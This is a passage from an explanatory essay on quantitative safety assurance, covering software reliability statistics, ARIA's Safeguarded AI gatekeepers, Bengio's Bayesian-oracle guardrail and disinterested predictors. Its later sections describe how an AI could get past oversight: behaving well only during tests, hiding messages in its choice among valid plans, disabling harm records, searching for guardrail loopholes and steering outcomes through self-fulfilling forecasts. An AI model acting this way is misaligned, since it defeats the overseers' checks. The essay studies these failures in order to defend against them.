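The calculations above also assume that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let an assessor doubt this. Their model has two unknowns, the probability that any one test fails and the probability that a failure follows a failure. If the second is 1, all the tests have the same outcome. A program that fails once in 10,000 demands then has a 99.99% chance of passing a run of any length, so a long run of passes is no better evidence than a single pass.

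Consider an assessor who is 75% confident that a program fails at most once in 100,000 demands and gives a 1% probability to correlated tests. In the worst case, the 1% belongs to a program that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands and whose tests are perfectly correlated. The other 24% belongs to a program that is equally bad but has independent tests. This is how the assessor's confidence that the program fails at most once in 10,000 demands changes:

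| Tests without failure | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 87% |
| 50,000 | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | 96.5% |
| 300,000 | 79% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

At first, tests without failures are evidence against the hypothesis that the program is bad and the tests are independent. But even the good program would be expected to fail about ten times in a million independent tests, so if a million tests produce no failures, correlated tests become the more likely explanation. All the tests may have been easy, the test generator may never have produced the inputs that cause failures, or the equipment may have failed to recognise a failure.

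A small doubt about whether tests are independent can also greatly weaken a reliability claim. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao give an example in which a program that can't be fault-free passes 100,000 tests without failure. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor assigns a 0.35% probability to the tests being positively correlated, the bound rises to one in ten.

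Confidence need not fall if the program may be fault-free, because clean tests never count against that possibility. With a 70% belief that the program is fault-free and a 1% belief in positive correlation, confidence rises towards 98.6% and stays there. A failure doesn't make the program safer, but it can also prevent the fall in confidence by ruling out perfect correlation, under which the other tests would have failed too. After enough further successes, confidence can approach certainty, although each failure greatly increases the number of tests required. An assessor who expects some failures and sees none should check the tests before running more.

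### Records that leave out the type of failure

Operating records may also lack important details. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can make two kinds of mistake: intervening when there is no danger, or missing a danger. A record might count these mistakes without distinguishing between them.

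Whether the record distinguishes types of error makes no difference until there is a failure, but then it can matter enormously. Suppose the assessor has beliefs only about the monitor's total error rate. These beliefs are consistent with a monitor that sometimes intervenes needlessly but never misses a danger. If the record shows one missed danger, it rules out such a monitor, and in the worst case no amount of further success restores the lost confidence. If the record shows only that a mistake occurred, the same calculation gives a more optimistic answer, suggesting that a finite number of successes is enough to restore confidence.

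An assessor can avoid this result by assuming from the start that neither kind of mistake is practically impossible, but restoring confidence after a failure may still take many more decisions. In one example with about 900 billion decisions before the failure, the monitor must make another 10 trillion, about 1,000 times as many as when the calculation ignores the types. If the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest.

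Even classifying the mistakes can be difficult. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, so the record depends on the accuracy of their simulation.

### Where a figure such as 90% could come from

All these results depend on the assessor's initial belief. In the table for 1,000 demands, an assessor who starts at 50% instead of 90% gets a bound seven times higher. For a simple reactor channel, the evidence for this belief might include a formal proof, a careful check of the specification and extensive tests. Littlewood and Rushby think such evidence could support a probability of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000, but they admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities.

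If about 30 comparable programs, developed in the same way, all turned out to be fault-free, this would support a 90% probability that the next one is fault-free, by the same statistics that apply to tests. However, few developers build 30 comparable programs, and years of operation without a failure do not prove that a program is fault-free. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal procedures for eliciting expert judgement, but say that the evidence may not determine a single correct value. If experts can defend different values, the assessor should show how much the conclusion changes between them.

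Such judgements call for caution. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of assessments made before operation that failed badly. Strigini adds that the problem is not human wickedness, so honest assessors can make such errors too.

The objection is stronger for a learned system. Salako and Zhao say that self-driving software "cannot be expected to be fault-free", which puts it in the first row of the table. An assessor can instead believe that the software meets a target failure rate, but it would be remarkable to have 90% confidence in a rate of one fatality per 9 billion miles before road tests begin. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, 69 million miles of driving raise that confidence only to 95%, so most of it predates the driving. If developers then retrain the network, both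 the initial belief and the mileage apply to the old version.

Zhao and colleagues reply that the belief can concern a separate safety subsystem instead of the learned part. This subsystem brings the car to a stop, uses no machine learning and is simple enough to verify by conventional methods. Sizewell B has a much similar arrangement. Retraining the network leaves the verified subsystem unchanged. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) also finds that prior knowledge helps substantially if the car's design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing. The car's design seems the right place to look for a defensible belief.

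But the subsystem has to be able to prevent the accidents in question. A simple sensor can detect an object 10 metres ahead, but it can't tell that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that retraining may also change how often the car gets into situations the subsystem handles badly. They consider it an unsolved problem how to support beliefs strong enough for the safety levels expected of self-driving cars.

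Another approach is to carry evidence over from the old version. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, develop bounds for cases where there is reason to think a system is at least as safe as it was before or in another environment. For a retrained network, someone would have to show that it is probably at least as safe as the old version, and retraining can make a network worse at situations it used to handle.

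The method is more practical when the target is less extreme. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that inspects offshore rigs and may fail at most once in 1,000 miles. If developers are already 90% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 miles, they need fewer than 1,000 miles without failure, compared with about 3,000 under the 3/n rule. Earlier tests could plausibly provide that initial confidence, but they could not provide it for a rate of one fatality in 9 billion miles.

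## Guaranteed safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) seeks quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems far more general than a reactor's protection system or a self-driving car, which each have one well-defined job. These include systems more intelligent than people. The paper proposes computing the risk of an AI system's actions within an explicit mathematical description of the world, and releasing the actions only if the risk is low enough. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme, which began with this idea but has since changed direction.

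### World model, specification and verifier

A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For each state and action, it gives a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. The set contains one distribution if the modeller knows the probabilities and many if they don't, as with human behaviour. A safety specification gives each combination of AI controller and world model a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that someone is injured within a year. A verifier computes or bounds that score, and the system passes if the result falls in a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to choose the range through collective deliberation.

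The taxiing study already had all three parts: a Markov chain as the world model, a rule about staying on the taxiway as the specification, and a model checker as the verifier. The new proposal requires more of the world model, which must cover every future effect relevant to the specification. It doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI system works internally, because the verifier checks only what the system would do.

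Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests can support modest claims. In their example, a car that drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles. (The calculation behind the 3/n rule gives only 63% confidence in that claim.) They doubt that tests are enough for more capable AI. The AI's surroundings will change, partly because of AI itself, and a system that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests. More tests of the same kind would not solve either problem.

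### What "guaranteed" covers

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. This is their scale for verifiers:

| Level | Method |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–2 | Improvised tests, then standardised ones |
| 3 | Tests generated at random from templates |
| 4–5 | Automated attacks, first from outside and then using the system's internal states |
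| 6–7 | Estimates that would become correct with unlimited computing time; level 7 adds a targeted search for failures |
| 8 | As level 7, with a known limit on the error after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The difference between levels 7 and 8 matters because a random search that will eventually find a fault affecting one input in a million will probably have found nothing after 1,000 inputs. A method at level 6 or 7 need not give a bound on how wrong its estimate could still be. The exact counting used on the ACAS Xu networks does better because it gives a valid bound whenever it stops.

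According to Dalrymple and colleagues, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or higher. But their definition of guaranteed safe AI also includes guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computing power, so anyone offered a "guaranteed safe" system would have to ask which level its verifier reached.

World models range from level 0, where there is no explicit model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. At level 1, a trained black box simulates the world. At level 2, machine learning produces causal models that people can compare with those in the scientific literature. Yoshua Bengio wants to use this approach to bound risk at run time. At level 3, experts fully audit the models, and at level 4, a proof connects them to the laws of physics. One system can mix levels, for example by using a stricter model for its sensors than for its users.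 A level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator would bound the risk only within the black-box simulation.

The scale for specifications goes up to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every situation. Many useful requirements are much simpler. For example, a DNA synthesiser must be unable to make listed pathogens, or a chip must stop working outside a given area. But nobody knows how to write a precise requirement that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the reader and the world.

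### A stronger claim about proof

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who helped write the paper, had made a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argued that proof is the only way to control AI more intelligent than people, because no intelligence can do what is provably impossible. In their view, anyone who wants an AI that never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons should run only versions that provably obey those rules. Under their plan, chips would run only programs that come with a safety proof, and the proofs would also cover the physics of sensors, memory and processors. They include the hardware because attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the chips.

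The argument from impossibility is valid, but it applies only to what the theorem describes. Even if a program is proven never to send a password over the network, a spy could still infer the password from the chip's power consumption if the model used in the proof omits the power supply. A more intelligent adversary would presumably be better at finding such omissions.

Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the approach is meant for AI that might manipulate people or copy itself to other computers, but not for AI that can discover and exploit new physical principles by calculation alone.

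### One decision on an electricity grid

ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", a system that checks an AI agent's actions against a world model and a specification before they take effect. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) named grid balancing as a possible demonstration but gave no worked example, so the figures here are invented.

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, so the grid operator pays some power stations to stand by. Every half hour, an AI system proposes how much of this reserve to hold. The specification requires the probability of a shortfall to be at most one in 10,000 per half hour.

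The world model includes two kinds of uncertainty. The error in forecasts of wind and demand follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 400 megawatts. The largest power station, which supplies 1,000 megawatts, may also fail. Nobody has a trustworthy probability for that failure, so the model gives none, and the verifier has to assume the worst case.

The AI proposes a reserve of 2,200 megawatts. If the power station fails, the remaining 1,200 megawatts can cover forecast errors of up to three standard deviations. The probability of a larger error is about one in 740, so the gatekeeper rejects the plan. The AI then proposes 2,500 megawatts, which covers errors of up to 3.75 standard deviations. This leaves a risk of about one in 11,000, so the gatekeeper releases the plan.

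If the model had given the power station a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the first plan would have passed easily, with a risk of about one in 730,000. The extra 300 megawatts make it unnecessary to rely on that estimate.

The AI may sometimes fail to find an acceptable plan in time. The grid has to keep running while the AI searches, so the gatekeeper needs a backup controller, perhaps one that holds a very large and expensive reserve. Ammann suggests a version of the Simplex architecture in which the verifier checks only a few moves ahead, which is easier than proving long-term safety. A monitor also compares incoming data with the world model. If forecast errors exceed what the model allows, the backup takes over, even though the proof is correct.

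Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for errors in the model itself. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the controller is safe within the model for n steps. Then the controller is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A year contains 17,520 half hours. If ε is one in 10,000, the formula guarantees only a 17% chance of a year without a shortfall, even for a controller that never fails inside the model. Guaranteeing a 99% chance would require ε to be below about one in 1.7 million. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 300 years of operation without a model error. Like the basic inequality, the formula counts every model error as a failure. A good monitor and backup could make the true risk much lower, but the operator would need evidence of how often they work.

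A thorough search for cheap plans will tend to find some that look cheap because the model underestimates their risk. If engineers measured ε on plans that human operators had chosen, it may be too low for the AI's plans. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of a similar effect in specifications, where a measurable proxy for harm may stop tracking real harm once a system optimises for it.

### What ARIA dropped and why

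The programme started in mid-2024 with three parts. Some teams would build tools for writing world models and checking proofs. One organisation would adapt leading AI models to write the models and proofs and to train controllers that a verifier could check. Other teams would apply the results in industry. Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade governments and companies to keep very powerful AI behind gatekeepers. To persuade them, the approach would have to make powerful AI safe to use within 15 years and meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

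ARIA planned to award the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme to a single non-profit organisation, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page. ARIA paid for up to five teams to prepare full proposals, then ended the competition without choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI models had improved faster than expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without this funding. Dalrymple had also thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected.

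ARIA later cancelled the second round of projects on physical systems such as grids but let the first round finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, it cancelled the round because AI progress had disproved the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

In May 2026 Ammann, by then the programme's director, published a new thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*. Under this thesis, the £18 million now goes to the tools, and the programme aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann's reasons for the new direction were that AI had progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

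ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award before anyone received the main funding, so these decisions do not reflect a failed trial of a gatekeeper. The assumption that ARIA says AI progress disproved was about access to powerful AI, not whether proofs can bound risk. Dalrymple had wanted to show, at least in simulation, that a learned controller with verified risk bounds could outperform ordinary controllers on a complex system, and that claim remains untested. Faster AI progress may make such a controller easier to build, but it is not evidence that the bounds would be useful. ARIA still lists grid balancing among the possible demonstrations.

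Cybersecurity is better suited to proofs, because engineers can describe a program's behaviour much more exactly than the weather or human behaviour. In HACMS, a US defence research programme, formally verified components such as the operating-system core seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. However, the proofs took so much work that the method was hard to extend to larger systems. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can make this easier. The projects range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

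According to ARIA, the teams must state which attacks and conditions their proofs cover, and a separate team will try to break each system. These attempts can reveal a false assumption, but they don't produce a failure rate, because the attackers choose their inputs. If one team fails to break a system, a better one might still succeed.

### Harms that are hard to model

Ammann says the most substantive critiques come from Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the worst threats from AI involve human bodies, minds and societies. Engineers used formal verification on the onboard computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars, but this did not prove that the landing would succeed. In one analysis of Mars missions, software accounted for only about a fifth of the risk of failure.

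The gap is much wider in biology. Dickson argues that scientists would have to simulate a new virus and the human body together over years to predict what the virus would do to a person. In 2022, researchers simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate data about the body's initial state. A map of one cubic millimetre of brain, about a millionth of the whole, is 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing the necessary progress in microbiology to a thousand years' work.

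Social harms are hard even to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, and a chatbot's developer cannot know where the chatbot's answers will end up.

Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the ARIA programme, objected that the proposal asks for a bound on the probability of harm, not a guarantee that harm never occurs. Dickson replied that this hardly helps against the threats that matter most, such as people trying to misuse a DNA synthesiser, where even a 1% failure rate is too high. Dickson also suspected that a guarantee with 50% confidence would need nearly as detailed a model as a guarantee with close to 100% confidence.

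This is plausible when harm depends on fine details that can't safely be ignored. But engineers can often use a conservative model instead of a detailed one. The braking rule, for example, needs only a deceleration that the tyres will always reach. Ammann's reply relies on such models. A model can guarantee that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value, and this may require only limits on the initial conditions, not complete measurements.

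Ammann applies the idea to viruses. A verifier would check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, instead of simulating a body. If no pair allows the virus to enter a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann acknowledges that the full scheme is beyond current abilities. The guarantee also depends on a complete list of the ways a sequence can cause harm. Dickson mentions that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into cells with a gene-editing tool, and a sequence could also encode a toxin.

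In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro describes a much simpler plan for DNA synthesisers. A biosafety board lists the permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper ensures that the machine makes nothing else. The plan requires no model of the human body, which shows that a strong guarantee does not always need a detailed model. But the machine cannot make a new sequence until the board approves it, and the proof doesn't cover the board's judgement.

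Ammann also excludes chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal specification of a safe one, and considers the method less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. Grids and supply chains are better candidates because people understand them well and their behaviour is not chaotic.

In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the method is feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI when they argue that it is necessary. The complaint is fair, because a verified grid controller doesn't make a chatbot or a coding agent safe. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together protect the infrastructure that a rogue AI or a criminal would attack. That is a good reason to build them, but protecting infrastructure is a different goal from guaranteeing the behaviour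 of the most capable AI systems.

### Checking specifications instead of proofs

Dickson accepted that AI would help to find proofs, but expected major help with models and specifications only from superintelligent AI, if at all. The AI-written proofs in the drone study support the first prediction. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann concludes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine those most carefully.

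If the grid specification limits only the probability of an unplanned shortfall, the AI could satisfy it by scheduling power cuts in the same district whenever supplies are low. Every proof would be correct, but the residents would reasonably object. A reviewer might find this gap by asking another AI system for plans that meet the specification but still look wrong. Ammann wants tools that produce such counterexamples, as well as ways for the people affected to help decide which risks are acceptable.

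A specification also leaves the AI free to choose among the plans that satisfy it. An untrustworthy system could hide a message in that choice. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the AI can only give the one correct answer or decline to answer. Many problems have more than one good solution, and for those the gatekeeper could instead limit how much information the choice can carry.

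Even a good specification helps only if the proof applies to the system in use. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that people who don't trust each other could check the same proof certificate. Dickson points out that buyers of a DNA synthesiser can't easily tell whether it matches the design in the proof, and that users of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine. Ammann treats this as an open problem and suggests that cryptography and supply-chain security could help.

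An overall risk bound also requires an estimate of how often a reviewed specification is still wrong. If one in 100 has a gap that leads to disaster, the overall risk is at least one in 100, even if the verifier's bound is one in a billion. The lack of figures on how often proved properties turn out false therefore matters even more when AI writes the proofs.

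## A guardrail that heeds the most cautious plausible theory

The gatekeeper in the grid example relied on a single world model, so an error in that model could invalidate the guarantee. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) assume instead that nobody knows which model is right. Their system keeps many possible models, which they call theories, and gives each a posterior, its probability given the data so far. A guardrail blocks an AI agent's proposed action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too high a probability of harm.

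Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right about the world, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority may overrule that member. Always adopting the most pessimistic forecast ensures that the committee never underestimates the harm, but it also lets a single crank block every action. The committee therefore has to exclude cranks but keep the member who is right.

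Take an invented example in which a warehouse robot proposes to crush a sealed crate. The system has three theories about the contents:

| Contents | Posterior | Chance that crushing the crate causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | 70% | 1% |
| Glass | 25% | 20% |
| Solvent | 5% | 90% |

The average forecast, weighted by the posteriors, is about 10%. If the crate contains solvent, this is far too low.

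### Independent data

If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the true theory is on the system's list with a prior above zero, the posterior of the true theory approaches 1 as data accumulate. Bengio and colleagues use this to justify a rule for bounding the probability of harm. The rule multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts, then takes the prediction of the theory with the largest product as the bound. For the crate, the products are 0.7%, 5% and 4.5%. The largest belongs to the glass theory, so the bound is the 20% that theory predicts.

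The proof is short. Let w* and h* be the posterior and the predicted harm of the true theory, and let w and h be those of the theory with the largest product. Once the true theory has the highest posterior,

w* × h ≥ w × h ≥ w* × h*.

Dividing by w* gives h ≥ h*, so the bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

The theorem shows that this happens eventually, but not how soon. If the crate contains solvent and the posteriors are still those in the table, the 20% bound is wrong.

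### Changing data

An agent's data are not independent, because its actions affect what it observes next, and the world may also change. The posterior probability of the true theory may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall far below its starting value.

For example, suppose a coin is fair, and a rival theory holds that it lands heads 90% of the time. Each theory starts with a probability of 50%. After one toss, the posterior probability of the true theory is 36% if the coin landed heads and 83% if it landed tails. The inverses of these probabilities are 2.8 and 1.2. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the average inverse is 2.0, which is the inverse of the original 50%.

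The average never rises, whatever the theories and the data. The inverse of the true theory's posterior is therefore a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality, which also underlies the certificates described earlier, limits how often it can grow large:

P(the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ × its prior) ≤ δ.

So there is at most a 10% chance that the true theory's posterior probability ever drops below a tenth of its prior. Bengio and colleagues show that this bound is essentially the best possible in general. Suppose there are two theories, and the first observation has a 10% probability under the true one and is certain under its rival. If that observation occurs and no later data distinguish the theories, a true theory with a small prior stays near a tenth of that prior forever.

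The guardrail uses this result to decide which theories to consider. It ranks them by posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is 0.1, the crate's guardrail keeps packaging and glass but drops solvent, so the bound is 20%. If α is 0.01, it keeps all three, so the bound rises to 90%.

If

α < δ × the prior of the true theory,

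then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail consults the true theory at every step. The highest forecast among the theories it consults is then at least the true probability of harm, for every action it considers.

To choose α, a developer needs a lower limit on the prior probability of a theory that nobody has identified. Setting this limit is easy if all theories on a finite list start out equally likely, but otherwise requires judgement.

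As with the shields described earlier, a limit on each action still lets the risk build up over a whole run. If the guardrail blocks every action whose bound exceeds c, the basic inequality gives

P(harm within T actions) ≤ δ + T × c.

The first term covers the chance that the guardrail ever drops the true theory, and the second covers the harm that can occur while the guardrail keeps it. With δ at 0.1, the total can't fall below 10%, however low c is.

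### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit problem, a standard machine learning exercise in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. There are ten actions, each with its own combination of ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. An action's average reward is the number of these features it has, and the reward on each try varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

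An episode lasts at most 25 steps, but if a reward exceeds a certain limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set the limit at the average reward that the best of the ten actions typically has. An action with that average causes an explosion half the time, so the agent's most attractive options tend to be the most dangerous. The researchers wanted to imitate cases in which a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

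The hidden list has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible values, and each is a theory with a prior of 1/1,024. For 90% confidence, δ is 0.1, so α must be below

0.1 / 1,024 ≈ 0.0001.

A theory with a posterior of one in 10,000 can therefore block an action, and at the start any of the 1,024 theories can. If α is 0.1 instead, the guardrail starts with only ten of the equally likely theories, so the true one has about a 1% chance of being among them.

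Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail and several values of the harm limit c. For comparison, they included a guardrail that uses the average forecast and one that uses the true theory, which a real guardrail would not know.

- With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action. The agent rarely died but earned little, even when c was high.
- With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened. Deaths were frequent and rewards were higher, except that at c = 0.1 the agent often died too early to earn much.
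- With α in between, the results resembled those of the average forecast, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, sometimes the reverse.
- The rule for independent data, which doesn't strictly apply here, was about as cautious as a very low α.

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths at c = 0.1. If every action carries a 10% risk, an agent has a 93% chance of dying within 25 steps.

The researchers also checked how often the bound was at least as high as the true risk. For large α this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly because the guardrail overestimated the risk of fairly safe actions. When the true risk was 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it, so a bound can have a good overall success rate and still fail on the dangerous actions the guardrail is meant to stop.

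So the theorem applies where the guardrail is least useful. The 90% guarantee requires an α at the cautious end of the range. At moderate values, where the agent can still earn something, the guardrail had no consistent advantage over the simple average. Limiting the risk over a whole episode requires even stricter conditions. To keep the total risk to 1%, a developer could set δ to 0.005 and c to 0.0002, but α would then have to be below about one in 200,000.

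### Theories that predict disaster

A realistic list of theories would be far longer. A common choice is to assign a prior of about 2⁻ᵏ to a theory that takes k bits to write down. If the true theory takes 100 bits, which is very short, α must be below about one in 10³¹ for 90% confidence.

Data can eliminate many wrong theories even at that level. If each observation halves a wrong theory's odds relative to the true one, those odds fall below one in 10³¹ after about a hundred observations, or somewhat more if the theory started with a higher prior. But no amount of data can eliminate a theory that has agreed with the truth so far and differs only in predicting that the next action will be a disaster. If adding that prediction to the true theory takes 100 extra bits, the resulting theory's posterior stays at about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the true theory's. That can still be above α, so the theory can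 block harmless actions indefinitely.

Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution among their open problems. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour, giving the system evidence that particular actions are harmless. This should help with actions the mentor has taken, but an advanced AI system would be most valuable for doing things nobody has done before.

### If the true theory is missing

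The proofs assume that the true theory is on the list. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the paper, points out that the bound guarantees nothing if it isn't. It also argues that for a system used in many open-ended settings, checking this assumption amounts to checking that the system's world model is adequate, which is the original safety problem.

Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. A coin is fair, but the system considers only two theories: that the coin is biased towards heads, and that it is equally biased towards tails. The posterior swings back and forth for ever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each theory in turn.

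They describe a partial remedy for independent data, in which the posterior concentrates on the listed theories closest to the truth. But a theory can predict ordinary observations very well and still be wrong about rare accidents, so the closest theory may not give a valid bound on harm. The criticism seems right for a general-purpose AI system. It applies less to a narrow one, such as a controller for a well-studied machine, where engineers may have good reason to think their list of theories is complete.

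### From the theorem to a working guardrail

A computer can calculate every posterior exactly for 1,024 theories, but not for a realistic list. The "oracle" in the paper's title is a hypothetical system that could do so for a realistic list. In a forum post introducing the work, also called *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one co-author agreed that obtaining such an oracle is the hard part and described the ambition as "a safety case involving proofs".

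Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the posteriors and to search for cautious theories quickly enough for use at run time. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a 2024 blog post, Bengio argues that such estimates can approach the true posteriors as computing power grows, without unlimited data. More computing power would then improve the guardrail, although in most accounts of AI catastrophe it increases the danger.

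A complete theory of the world may also be too large to handle, so the researchers would like bounds that need only partial explanations, such as the ones people give for how a plan could go wrong. Someone also has to define harm. The system could treat an instruction in ordinary language as ambiguous, keep several interpretations, and go by the most cautious plausible one.

Another difficulty is that one theory might predict when harm occurs, while another predicts only when someone records it. The two agree as long as the records are correct. If an agent disables the recording, the data start to favour the second theory, under which unrecorded harm doesn't count. With a small enough α, however, the guardrail very probably still uses both theories until the first recording failure. If the first theory also treats tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the tampering before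 it happens.

The last open problem is error in the learned estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the estimator wrongly clears one in every 10,000 dangerous actions. The guardrail will almost always block a single dangerous action proposed at random, but an agent that tries 10,000 variations has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes, if the errors are independent. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find such loopholes, and they have no answer yet.

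Experiments with cruder guardrails suggest that prediction errors matter in practice. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examines guardrails that use a learned model to predict the results of an LLM agent's actions. Relying more on the predictions did not steadily improve safety. The most useful design gave real protection in some settings, but its benefit varied between models and environments, and it could reduce the number of tasks completed and cost much more to run. These guardrails don't consult a set of theories chosen by posterior, so the experiments don't test the theorem.

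### Training a predictor with no stake in the outcome

A predictor with a goal of its own could make errors that serve that goal, which would be worse in a guardrail than random errors. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to bound the probability that training produces such a predictor. The work comes from LawZero, a non-profit organisation where Bengio is scientific director. LawZero calls its predictor Scientist AI and intends it to serve as a guardrail for other AI systems (*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026).

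Bengio and colleagues trace hidden goals to the way developers train current models. The models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and then receive rewards for answers that evaluators like. The proposed predictor only estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data separate facts from claims, so they contain "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards" rather than "the Earth is accelerating upwards". The predictor should separately assign a probability to the claim itself.

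Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in it may reward, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers cause after release. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes, as well as training several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts turned out best in use. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause a run on the bank, so choosing the most accurate forecaster could favour one that makes its own predictions come true. The predictor may still forecast the consequences of its answers, and later training runs may use records of what happened.

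The formal definition of consequence-invariant training uses relabelling. If we swap the labels of future outcomes that the prior treats as interchangeable, training must treat the relabelled predictor exactly as it treated the original.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a random walk on a line, where announcing that a step to the right is likely makes that step more likely. A predictor could steer the walk to position +5 by announcing "right" whenever the walk is to the left of +5 and "left" whenever it is to the right. But left and right are interchangeable here, so a consequence-invariant predictor that pulls towards +5 must pull equally towards −5, and cannot steer the walk to one rather than the other. The symmetry doesn't rule out steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio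 and colleagues have not analysed.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Separate code withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, despite this guardrail, using it raises the odds of the harm by more than a chosen factor, compared with a system that never answers. With a factor of 2, a background risk of one in a million may rise to about two in a million, and one of 10% may rise to 18%. The definition uses probabilities from the exact Bayesian posterior, not the predictor's estimates.

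The theorem groups all possible predictors by their training loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the posterior. It then uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the network's weights are random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within any group.

At every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

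This is true because training mostly moves predictors from groups with high loss to groups with low loss. Whichever group a predictor ends up in, the chance that it is dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance is an average of the groups' chances, so it has the same upper limit. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000, the final probability is at most one in a million.

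Those figures are invented, and Bengio and colleagues don't compute real ones. The theorem alone is no reason to think the product is small. If one in a billion predictors in the starting group was dangerous, but training always produced a dangerous one, C_bad would be at least a billion. The theorem would still be true, but the bound would be at least 1.

### Why such predictors might be rare

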